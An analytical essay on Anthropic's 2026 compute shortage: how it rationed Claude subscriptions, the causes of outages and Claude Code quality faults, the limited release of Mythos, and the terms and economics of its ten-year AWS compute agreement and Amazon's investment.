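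How far Anthropic may have underestimated its growth depends on what it expected. If it had placed an order at the end of 2024, when its run rate was $1 billion, for capacity to arrive 15 months later, it would have expected a run rate by then of about $18 billion assuming tenfold annual growth, $7.5 billion assuming fivefold growth, or $4 billion assuming threefold growth. The actual figure was around $30 billion. The tenfold forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.7, and the threefold forecast by a factor of more than seven. If Anthropic planned for much less than tenfold growth, its caution explains more of the gap than the surge of early 2026 does.

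Spending on compute grew far more slowly than revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was up 1,368 per cent on a year earlier and compute costs were up 300 per cent, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, its first in the six quarters covered by the prospectus. Patel had said in February that the company was telling investors to expect profits from 2028. Amodei thinks AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand, which would mean that Anthropic had underestimated it.

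Still, a larger order might not have looked sensible in early 2025. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was $386 million. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar it took in, so investors would have had to pay for any extra compute. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, but most of that came from money it raised that year. Its December 2024 plan to use Rainier's hundreds of thousands of chips was also already ambitious for a company with a run rate of about $1 billion.

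The cost of ordering too little compute had also risen. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic took in about $1.14 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, so each missing dollar of compute would have cost it only about 14 cents in profit. At that margin, the smallest order in the earlier example would be the best one. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $6.80 per dollar, so each missing dollar cost it nearly $6 in profit, which favours the largest order in the example.

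Caution was therefore reasonable when Anthropic was ordering most of its capacity for early 2026, though it left the company with little spare capacity for a surge in demand. By February 2026 caution was harder to justify, because sales were growing faster, each dollar spent on serving compute was probably bringing in much more revenue than a year earlier, and Anthropic had more money. In the interview that month, Amodei criticised companies that commit "$100 billion here or $100 billion there" without enough thought. Less than ten weeks later, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS, a much larger bet on future demand than his comments had suggested. Anthropic may still have thought carefully about that sum, and talks may already have been under way in February.

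New orders could do little to help customers in March and April. Anthropic could raise prices, take chips from research or limit how much people used Claude. Heim expects prices to rise eventually, but he says AI companies currently prefer limits because limits give everybody at least some access.

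## How Anthropic rationed Claude, and which problems were faults

Claude subscribers have two usage limits, one for each five-hour session and one for each week. In March and April 2026 Anthropic changed how quickly people used up their session limits, which programs they could run on a subscription and how long Claude thought by default. Over the same weeks Claude's services kept failing, and Claude Code had faults that Anthropic did not fully explain until 23 April.

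Subscribers could see both the limits and the faults as getting less for the same price, and many people blamed a shortage of compute. Anthropic's statements support that explanation for the limits, but the evidence that a shortage caused the faults is much weaker.

### Less thinking by default

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. This setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts, so lowering it reduces the tokens and compute used per task. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Claude Code users could switch back to high, but Pro subscribers using Cowork or the desktop app could not.

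Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens. Anthropic's later engineering account, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, put more emphasis on delays. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster.

Neither explanation mentions a shortage of chips, though the change would have eased one. Anthropic went back to high effort on 7 April, when it was still short of capacity. This timing suggests that saving compute was not the main purpose, although the complaints may have forced the reversal.

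### Double allowances outside peak hours

From 13 to 28 March Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance outside its weekday peak, 5 a.m. to 11 a.m. Pacific time. The offer covered free, Pro, Max and Team users but not Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). The extra use did not count towards the weekly limit.

Anthropic called the offer "a small thank you" to its users, according to Engadget's *Anthropic is doubling Claude's usage limits during off-peak hours* (2026). The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* describes it as a way to spread the load more evenly. It could do that only if people postponed work they would have done at the peak. Anyone who kept their usual hours and also used the bonus in the evening added to the total load without relieving the peak.

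### Faster-draining sessions at the peak

On 26 March Anthropic changed its session limits so that free, Pro and Max users would use them up faster during the weekday peak. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, announced the change on X and said its purpose was "to manage growing demand for Claude", according to The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours*. Weekly limits stayed the same.

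Shihipar expected about 7 per cent of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, PiunikaWeb reported. Pro subscribers were the most affected. On the largest Max plan, only about 2 per cent would notice a difference.

Anthropic did not say how much faster sessions would run down, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a subscriber gets 100 units per five-hour session and gives Claude Code a new task every half-hour. Each task uses 10 units off-peak and 15 at the peak.

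| Weekday session (Pacific time) | Tasks before the limit | Time before the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Noon to 5 p.m. | 10 | 5 hours |
| 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 8 | 4 hours |
| 5 a.m. to 10 a.m. | about 6.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The subscriber who starts at 5 a.m. runs out at 8:20 and has to wait until 10 for a new session, so Anthropic runs a third less work for them in the first session. If the weekly limit still counts each task as 10 units, the subscriber can make up the missing work in the evening, when Anthropic has more chips free. Under the March bonus, the noon session would have had 200 units, enough to run two such agents all afternoon.

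A lighter user who gives Claude four tasks in a peak session uses 60 units instead of 40 and never reaches the limit. Anthropic could therefore reduce the load at its busiest hours while affecting only 7 per cent of users. Those users were presumably among the heaviest, so their share of the load was probably much larger than 7 per cent.

The new rule also conflicted with the terms of the March bonus. Anthropic had promised that peak-hour allowances would stay unchanged during the promotion and that limits would return to "standard levels at all hours" afterwards. But it cut the peak allowance two days before the promotion ended and kept the cut in place until 6 May, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026).

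### OpenClaw and other outside tools

OpenClaw is a free program for running AI agents around the clock, for example to clear an inbox or manage a calendar. It relies on other companies' models, and until April many people connected it to Claude through an ordinary subscription. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that on Friday 3 April, Cherny announced this would stop the next day. Subscribers could still use Claude with OpenClaw, but had to pay for their usage through the API or a new "extra usage" option.

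Anthropic told customers that the policy applied to all third-party harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Users Will Need to Pay More for OpenClaw*. Harnesses are programs that give a model tools and run it in a loop. Anthropic wrote in its email that such tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Cherny said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

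The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw and says a single copy could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of Claude in a day at API prices. Even the lower figure comes to $30,000 a month, or 150 times the price of a $200 Max plan. But session and weekly limits would have stopped most subscribers long before that. The article also says heavy users' usage would have cost more than five times what they paid if it had been billed through the API, which is probably closer to what Anthropic was giving away.

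An agent that runs all day can use up every session, including those when a human subscriber would be asleep. Flat-rate plans depend on most customers using less than their limit, so fairly few such agents could take a large share of the capacity. Charging for each token saves compute only if some users cut back or leave. Many had reason to, since some reported that their costs would rise 10- to 50-fold. Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30 per cent on prepaid usage.

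Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had joined OpenAI in February. He accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He and the investor Dave Morin tried to talk Anthropic out of the change, but by their account they delayed it by only a week. Subscriptions still covered Anthropic's own agents, Claude Code and Cowork, so the change gave the company a commercial advantage and also reduced some of the load on its chips.

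Cherny was fairly open about this preference, saying that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API". In May, Anthropic let subscribers use outside tools again with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). That suggests Anthropic cared more about capping the use of outside tools than about banning them.

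### Claude Code on the cheapest plan

In the week of the AWS agreement, some visitors to Anthropic's pricing page found Claude Code missing from the $20 Pro plan. Anthropic's head of growth said this was a test on about 2 per cent of new sign-ups, and that usage had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Gergely reported that one paying Pro customer lost Claude Code within days of subscribing.

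A test this small could save very little compute. Anthropic was more likely trying to find out how many people would pay for a Max plan to get Claude Code. Nolan also cites a report that Anthropic had moved its enterprise customers to pricing based on consumption, which one analyst thought could triple the bill for heavy users. With this change and the one for OpenClaw, more of the heaviest users had to pay for each extra task.

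### Outages

Anthropic (2026) publishes the percentage of the past 90 days that each of its services was available. The table shows the figures for 31 March and 10 June, the second of which cover the period from mid-March. The hours in brackets are the equivalent downtime.

| 90 days to | claude.ai website | API | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 98.89% (24 hours) | 99.04% (21 hours) | 99.27% (16 hours) |
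| 10 June 2026 | 98.82% (25 hours) | 99.17% (18 hours) | 99.02% (21 hours) |

Established cloud providers typically aim for 99.99 per cent uptime, according to The Decoder, which allows about 13 minutes of downtime in 90 days. David Hsu, founder of the software platform Retool, preferred Claude Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) says the API's availability up to late April was below what businesses usually expect.

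Claude also had more days of serious disruption than its rivals, by Ookla's count. Ookla collects users' reports of faults, and counts a day as disrupted when a service gets more than ten times its own median number of reports. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disrupted days across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, and ChatGPT for two, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. But Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, so its median was probably low, and its growing number of users made the threshold easier to pass.

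Anthropic gave causes for two of the larger outages, and neither was a lack of chips. On 11 March, a database slowed severely after routine maintenance, and people could not load Claude's website or log in to Claude Code for about three hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). The API kept working. On 26 and 27 March, a network problem caused errors in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic fixed it by moving the work to healthy equipment, according to its *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026).

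Three other incident reports give no cause:

- On 2 March, when Claude was at the top of the US app rankings, the website and logins had problems for about four hours (*Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code*).
- On 6 April, logins and some chats failed for an hour and a half (*Elevated errors on Claude.ai*).
- On 15 April, errors hit the website, the API and Claude Code, and Anthropic took nearly three hours to resolve them all (*Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code*).

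All three overlapped with the weekday peak. Heavy demand may have caused them, but engineers also tend to make changes during working hours, and those changes can break things too. Login failures are less likely to come from a shortage of AI chips, because signing in depends on databases and ordinary servers. A rush of new users can overload those as well, but more Trainium chips would not have fixed that.

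Many incidents were smaller. Anthropic's log lists about two dozen between 17 and 31 March, including one caused by a faulty release of the desktop app, which more compute would not have prevented. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 49 incidents in April, when at least one was open 6 per cent of the time. The Information reported that reliability had slipped because server capacity was not keeping pace with demand. That is plausible for some of the errors Anthropic never explained, but the published causes of other outages do not support it.

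### Three mistakes in Claude Code

On 23 April Anthropic published its account of why Claude Code had got worse. It traced the complaints to three changes, which also affected Cowork and the kit developers use to build their own agents. It said the API was unaffected.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Less careful work |
| Bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
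| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The bug came from an attempt to reduce computation. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for earlier edits are available to the model at each step. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the cached copy of the conversation expired and Claude had to process all of it again. Anthropic decided to remove the old reasoning at that point so there would be less to process.

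The software should have deleted the earlier reasoning once, when the user came back, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind what it was doing. Anthropic's reviewers and automated tests missed the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce.

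The deletions also broke prompt caching, which works only when the text matches what the model has read before. Anthropic believes this is why some users used up their limits unusually fast. Without caching, the 40-call coding job in the earlier example costs nearly six times as much.

Anthropic added the instruction to write less when it released Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had found no problem in several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction and on 23 April reset the usage limits of all subscribers.

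### Which complaints this explains

Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models themselves were not to blame. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the symptoms varied because each change reached different users at different times. In early April, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, found Claude Code sloppy and repetitive even with effort set to the maximum. The bug could explain this, but the lower default effort cannot, because he was not using the default.

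In late March, some subscribers reported reaching their five-hour limit in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. The peak-hour rule alone could hardly explain this for someone whose session normally lasted five hours, because peak use would have to count 15 times as much as usual. Combining the illustrative peak rate of 1.5 with a complete lack of caching could come close, cutting a five-hour session to about 35 minutes.

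But pforret's *Timeline of Claude Session Limits* dates the first complaints about fast-draining limits to around 23 March, three days before the bug appeared. Anthropic may have switched on the peak-hour rule before announcing it. Shihipar also blamed compute-heavy cache misses when people resumed long conversations, which can happen without any bug.

Some complaints about quality don't fit the dates either. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, appears to have written a widely shared analysis which found that in late February, before any of the three changes, Claude began reading less code before making edits. Cherny replied that she had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had hidden Claude's full reasoning from view without reducing it. Between 11 and 15 April none of the three mistakes should have affected anyone with an up-to-date copy of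 Claude Code, yet the complaints continued. When Anthropic published its account, one user said Claude Code had been barely usable for the past couple of days, after all the fixes.

Outside measurements don't establish how bad the decline was. Dave Kennedy, who runs the cybersecurity firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 per cent drop in the quality of Claude's code. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 per cent of its test tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared models, so its results would probably not reflect faults in Claude Code.

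The main alternative explanation is that Anthropic weakened Claude on purpose to save compute. Gergely notes that the changes conveniently reduced the load. Two of them reduced the number of tokens used per task, and Anthropic intended the third to save tokens too. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The API wasn't affected, but that doesn't prove much, because API customers pay for every token and Anthropic had less reason to cut their use.

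The bug is better evidence for Anthropic's version, because it made Claude reread text, which used more compute. The company also reversed all three changes while it was still short of compute. But the shortage may have contributed indirectly, because long reasoning feels slower when chips are busy, which gives engineers more reason to shorten it.

### How Anthropic told its customers

Subscribers learned about the peak-hour limits from an employee's posts on X, after days of complaints. One subscriber called the change a rug pull, and another cancelled after a week without an answer. PiunikaWeb called it "pretty rough" that people paying $200 a month had to look for a social media post to understand their limits. Shihipar acknowledged the frustration and said he probably should not have "dunked" on a user in an earlier reply.

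Critics also accused Anthropic of quietly lowering the default effort. The company replied that it had listed the change in its changelog and shown users a notice in Claude Code. That is a reasonable defence of this change, though most users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The defence doesn't cover the peak-hour limits, which affected people's allowances before many of them knew why.

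The harshest criticism was that Anthropic had been "gaslighting" its customers by suggesting that nothing was wrong. The company began investigating the reports in early March but did not publish its findings until seven weeks later. It said the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. In reply to Nolan, it rejected the claim that it had not been transparent and said the faults had "specific technical causes" that it had documented in full. In the same statement, it acknowledged that its infrastructure had "been stretched to meet" demand, "particularly at peak hours". It promised to explain product decisions in more depth through a new account for developers.

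### Whether Anthropic held back Mythos for lack of compute

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model much more capable than Opus, but gave access only to selected organisations. It said Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to prepare. A programme called Project Glasswing let cybersecurity professionals use the model first to strengthen their systems, according to Fortune (2026).

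Some observers suspected that Anthropic lacked the resources to run Mythos for everyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier said the company was already struggling to meet demand and might not have enough computing power to share the model more widely, according to AI Directory's summary of a Financial Times report. The best evidence came from a draft blog post that Anthropic made public by accident. In it, the company described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", The Information reported.

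The draft shows that cost was an obstacle to a general release, but it doesn't show that the safety concerns were a pretext. If Anthropic had only wanted to ration an expensive model, it could have sold access to the highest bidders. Instead, it chose customers who could use the model for defence. OpenAI also reportedly limited a similar model to a small group that week, but it was short of compute too, so its decision fits either explanation.

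On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos. Its safeguards pass certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, including some legitimate ones, to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. But Fable 5 also cost about half as much as the April version of Mythos, as *Behold Mythos!* reports, and Anthropic had gained more chips by renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May. The release date is therefore consistent with both improved safeguards and an easing of the compute shortage.

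## What Anthropic bought from AWS

Three days before Anthropic explained the faults in Claude Code, it announced that it would be getting more chips. It promised "meaningful compute in the next three months" but gave no date for most of the 5 gigawatts. Subscribers who were hitting their limits that week could hope for some relief by about 20 July.

### What was due in 2026

| When | What the companies announced |
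|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | "Significant" new Trainium2 capacity |
| Later in 2026 | Trainium3 capacity at scale |
| By the end of 2026 | Nearly 1 GW of Trainium2 and Trainium3 together |
| No date | The other 4 GW or so, Trainium4, and more inference in Asia and Europe |

Trainium2 chips could ease the shortage soonest, because Anthropic already ran Claude on more than a million of them and its engineers had little new code to write. Amazon had almost certainly started building the second-quarter capacity well before the agreement, since data centres take so long to build. In the short run, the agreement probably gave Anthropic a claim on machines that Amazon could otherwise have rented to other customers.

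Trainium3 was less certain. Anthropic had to adapt its software to the new chip, and Amazon's announcement listed the "delivery timing of Trainium chips" among the predictions that might turn out wrong. Amazon also named the supply of memory chips as a risk.

By a rough estimate, nearly 1 gigawatt would add about as much power as the million chips behind Claude needed in April. Amazon's Indiana campus opened with seven of its 30 planned buildings, and the full campus is meant to draw up to 2.2 gigawatts. If every building takes an equal share, those seven draw about 0.5 gigawatts. If they also held most of Project Rainier's nearly 500,000 chips, each Trainium2 chip needs about 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, so a million chips need about 1 gigawatt.

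On those assumptions, the 2026 deliveries would roughly double the electrical power behind Claude on AWS. They would more than double the computing capacity, because some of the new chips would be Trainium3. Both estimates also depend on the new gigawatt being in addition to what Anthropic already had. Anthropic calls the 5 gigawatts "new capacity", but Amazon doesn't in its announcement.

Anthropic said the new capacity was for training as well as for running Claude, so only part of it would go to people who were hitting limits. Serving customers accounted for 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The same share of the new capacity would be about 270 megawatts.

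The chips would also arrive gradually. If the new capacity rose steadily from nothing on 20 April to 1 gigawatt on 31 December, it would provide about 0.35 gigawatt-years of computing in 2026, as much as 1 gigawatt running for about four months. The most the agreement could supply is 5 gigawatts for ten years, or 50 gigawatt-years. Less than 1 per cent of that would be available to ease the shortage in 2026.

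The other 4 gigawatts could not help the customers who complained in March and April. Anthropic bought them to meet the demand it expected in 2027 and later.

### The chips and where they would run

Amazon describes all 5 gigawatts as Trainium capacity. The spending commitment also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. A core is the part of a processor that carries out one stream of instructions.

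Agents need general-purpose processors as well as AI chips, for steps such as running a test or searching a file. The login systems and databases behind some of the spring's outages also run on general-purpose processors. Neither company said what Anthropic would use the Graviton cores for, but a shortage of them could slow Claude down even with plenty of Trainium available.

Besides Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, Anthropic can buy later generations as Amazon releases them. This keeps Anthropic from being stuck with old hardware under a contract that runs to 2036, when the Trainium2 servers Amazon launched in 2024 will be about 12 years old. But neither company said whether Amazon must reserve any later chips for Anthropic or what they would cost, so upgrading could be expensive.

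Anthropic also said it would use extra capacity for Claude in Bedrock, which Amazon says runs most of its inference on Trainium. Sales through cloud marketplaces, including Google's and Microsoft's as well as Amazon's, brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Chips that serve Bedrock customers don't directly help someone on a $20 Pro plan, although they may take some load off Anthropic's own API.

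Both companies promised more inference capacity in Asia and Europe to serve Claude's international customers. Local data centres shorten response times, and some customers need their data to stay in their region. Chips in Asia could also help with the weekday peak. In summer, Anthropic's peak hours run from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. Tokyo time, when local use should be low, so Anthropic could send some American and European requests there. Chips in Europe would be less useful for this because the peak falls in the European afternoon. The companies gave no locations, amounts or dates for the new capacity.

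### The contract in the prospectus

The April announcements didn't make clear whether "more than $100 billion" was a plan or an obligation. Six months later, Anthropic's prospectus showed that the company was obliged to spend at least $110.0 billion with AWS from May 2026 to April 2036. That minimum didn't change when Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November, although its minimum with Google rose from about $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

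Spread evenly over ten years, the $110 billion minimum is $11 billion a year, or about $917 million a month. The yearly amount is more than twice Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It was a little over a third of the company's $30 billion run rate when it signed in April, and about 16 per cent of annualised revenue by the third quarter, when quarterly revenue reached $16.96 billion. The minimum became easier to afford only because sales kept growing, and Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus, as Kahn reports, that it has to expand revenue rapidly to meet its compute commitments.

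Zinner reports that Anthropic can end the agreement only if Amazon commits an uncured material breach, meaning a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix. Amazon would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before Anthropic could leave. A fall in demand for Claude would not let Anthropic end the agreement, nor would a cheaper or faster chip from another supplier.

Anthropic can exit its agreements with other suppliers more easily. It can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, according to Sean, and it can leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends. Neither right appears in the reported terms of the Amazon agreement. A ten-year minimum with almost no exit gives Amazon a much stronger reason to build data centres that it might otherwise struggle to fill. In return, Anthropic presumably got a lower price or earlier access to capacity.

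### How the true-up works

If Anthropic uses only $80 billion of AWS services by April 2036, it owes a true-up payment of $30 billion. It will then have paid $110 billion in all, 37.5 per cent more than the agreed price of the services it used. If it uses $130 billion, it pays that amount and no true-up.

How often Amazon compares spending with the minimum matters a lot, but the reported terms don't specify it. The table shows an illustrative case, in billions of dollars, in which Anthropic's spending starts slowly. The minimum is $11 billion a year, or $33 billion over three years.

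| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS services used | 4 | 12 | 17 | 33 |
| True-up if Amazon checks every year | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| True-up if Amazon checks once, after year 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic uses the same amount in both cases, but the yearly check costs it an extra $7 billion. A real contract with yearly checks would probably set a lower minimum for the early years, when Amazon has delivered little capacity, and a higher one later.

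The minimum also affects which chips Anthropic uses. Until Anthropic reaches it, sending more work to AWS doesn't increase what it will eventually pay Amazon, while sending that work to another supplier adds to its costs unless it has a minimum to meet there too. Anthropic has the software to shift work between suppliers. It tells investors that it manages its compute "as a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. So it has good reason to fill its AWS capacity first, even when chips elsewhere would be slightly cheaper.

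Sean reports that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity. If so, it is unclear how the minimum works when Amazon delivers late, since Anthropic could owe a true-up for chips it never had the chance to use. The contract's exceptions to the true-up probably cover this case, but their details are not public.

### Whether $110 billion could pay for 5 gigawatts

Readers of the April announcements could easily take $100 billion as the price of 5 gigawatts. If all 5 gigawatts ran for the whole ten years, the minimum would come to

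$110 billion ÷ (5 GW × 10 years) = $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year.

In his February interview with Patel, Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. This was a quick industry-wide estimate. The industry relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, and Trainium may well be cheaper. Even so, his figure is about five to seven times the $2.2 billion.

Running 5 gigawatts from the first day is also unrealistic, since Amazon promised less than 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. The table adds two slower cases, both averaging 0.5 gigawatts in the first year. In the second row, capacity then rises by 1 gigawatt a year to 4.5 in the fifth year and stays at 5 for the last five years. In the third row, it averages 1 gigawatt after the first year. All three cases assume that Anthropic spends the whole minimum on Trainium capacity, that the chips run all the time and that the cost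 of a gigawatt doesn't change over the ten years.

| Capacity | Gigawatt-years | Minimum per gigawatt-year | Ten-year cost at Amodei's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GW from the first day | 50 | $2.2 billion | $500 billion to $750 billion |
| Rising to 5 GW over five years | 37.5 | $2.9 billion | $375 billion to $563 billion |
| Staying at 1 GW after the first year | 9.5 | $11.6 billion | $95 billion to $143 billion |

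Only the third case fits the minimum. Based on Amodei's estimate, $110 billion would pay for about the capacity that Amazon promised to provide by the end of 2026 and keep it running until 2036.

Assuming constant costs may overstate the total, because old chips get cheaper to rent. If a gigawatt costs $10 billion in the first year, the bottom of Amodei's range, and 10 per cent less in each later year, the second case costs about $215 billion, still nearly twice the $110 billion minimum. For the minimum to cover that case at a constant price, a gigawatt of Trainium would have to cost at least 70 per cent less than Amodei's estimate.

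Some of the $110 billion will also pay for things other than Trainium. Twenty million Graviton cores at an illustrative one cent an hour would cost about $1.75 billion a year, leaving $9.25 billion a year for everything else. If Anthropic's payments for the million Trainium2 chips it already had count towards the minimum, even less is left for new capacity.

Anthropic's compute spending suggests that the $2.2 billion figure is too low. The company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, or $22.4 billion at an annual rate. At $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year, that would pay for about 10 gigawatts. But Amodei said the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. It is very hard to believe that Anthropic alone was running 10 gigawatts while it capped its subscribers' use at peak hours.

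The third quarter gives an even less believable result. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure, which at the same price would pay for about 18 gigawatts. That spending may overstate what a gigawatt normally costs Anthropic, because Rijo reports $5 billion of short-term compute in the quarter, and capacity rented at short notice tends to be expensive. Excluding the $5 billion still gives nearly 9 gigawatts. These calculations treat all the spending as chip rent, which is not quite right, but correcting for that would hardly close so large a gap.

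One published comparison goes much too far in the other direction. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* matches the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX with the 300 megawatts of Colossus 1, which works out at $50 billion per gigawatt-year. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes the fee as part of an "expanded deal", so it probably covers more than that site. Anthropic was also paying for capacity that was available almost immediately and that it could give up at 90 days' notice. The monthly fee is still a useful comparison because it is higher than the average $917 million a month that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. If the Amazon minimum were the full price of 5 gigawatts, Anthropic would be getting far more capacity from Amazon than it gets from SpaceX, for less money.

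The $110 billion is therefore best understood as a minimum payment, and dividing it by the 5-gigawatt maximum doesn't give a price per gigawatt. Anthropic will probably pay several times the minimum if it takes most of the 5 gigawatts, but may pay little more than the minimum if it takes only about 1 gigawatt.

This also makes Amodei's change of direction since February less abrupt than it first appears. The minimum covers about a fifth of the possible capacity, which limits Anthropic's losses if demand disappoints, and the agreement leaves room to grow to 5 gigawatts if it doesn't. How good the deal is depends on whether Anthropic can claim the rest of the capacity when it wants it or would have to negotiate with Amazon again.

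### What the companies have kept private

The prospectus came with 33 exhibits, but the AWS compute contract isn't among those listed in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The material contracts on the list include two office leases and an arrangement for matching donations. Anthropic did file its financing agreements with AWS, under which Amazon invests more as capacity arrives, but it redacted the capacity amounts. US securities rules let a company redact information that it treats as confidential and not material to investors.

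Those amounts would have been the best clue to the delivery schedule after 2026, which neither company has published. The announcements would fit Amazon adding 1 gigawatt a year and reaching 5 at the end of 2030, or delivering most of the capacity in the early 2030s. The difference is very important for Anthropic if its sales keep growing at close to their early 2026 rate.

The price of each chip is also private. At the earlier estimate of 1 kilowatt per Trainium2 chip, Amodei's range is equivalent to $1.14 to $1.71 per chip per hour, while $2.2 billion per gigawatt-year would be only 25 cents. Without the real figure, outsiders can't tell how many chips the minimum buys or whether Anthropic got a discount for its long commitment. They also don't know whether the price falls as the chips age, which could change the total cost substantially over ten years.

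The companies have also not disclosed any penalty for late delivery. Amazon might owe Anthropic a refund, a lower minimum or nothing. A long enough delay might count as a material breach, but that depends on deadlines that are not public either. Even a refund might not cover Anthropic's losses. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in several dollars of revenue, so the sales it lost while waiting for chips could be worth far more than the rent it saved.

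## Amazon's investment and the other motives for the deal

On the day Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, with $5 billion paid immediately and up to $20 billion later. A company that only needed chips could have ordered them without selling shares to its supplier or making a ten-year commitment, so both sides probably had other motives too.

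### The first $5 billion

Amazon bought nonvoting preferred shares at a valuation of $350 billion before the new investment, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and investors had since offered to buy in at more than $800 billion. Bloomberg took this as a sign that Amazon got better terms than other recent investors. But if the $380 billion included the $30 billion raised, as such figures usually do, February's investors paid about the same price, and Amazon's advantage was that it could still get that price in late April.

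That advantage was worth several billion dollars. Amazon's $5 billion bought about 1.4 per cent of Anthropic. At a valuation of $800 billion, Anthropic could have sold the same shares for about $11.4 billion. It may have accepted the lower price as part of the cost of getting capacity. Another possibility is that the companies settled the price before the higher offers arrived. Google's purchase of the same class of shares, under an agreement signed in March, supports this explanation.

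### Who has to meet the milestones

Amazon's April announcement tied the further $20 billion to "certain commercial milestones". Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter describes the $20 billion as a facility that Anthropic can draw on when it chooses. None of it was available on the first day, and more becomes available as AWS capacity reaches agreed milestones.

Accounts differ on whether Amazon or Anthropic has to meet these milestones. Zinner, describing Anthropic's prospectus, writes that the money comes in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets them. But Amazon's quarterly report uses the words "as we reach certain delivery milestones of compute capacity", and Cape Fear Advisors also attribute the milestones to Amazon in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon's wording is the better evidence, because Amazon is a party to the agreement and is building the data centres.

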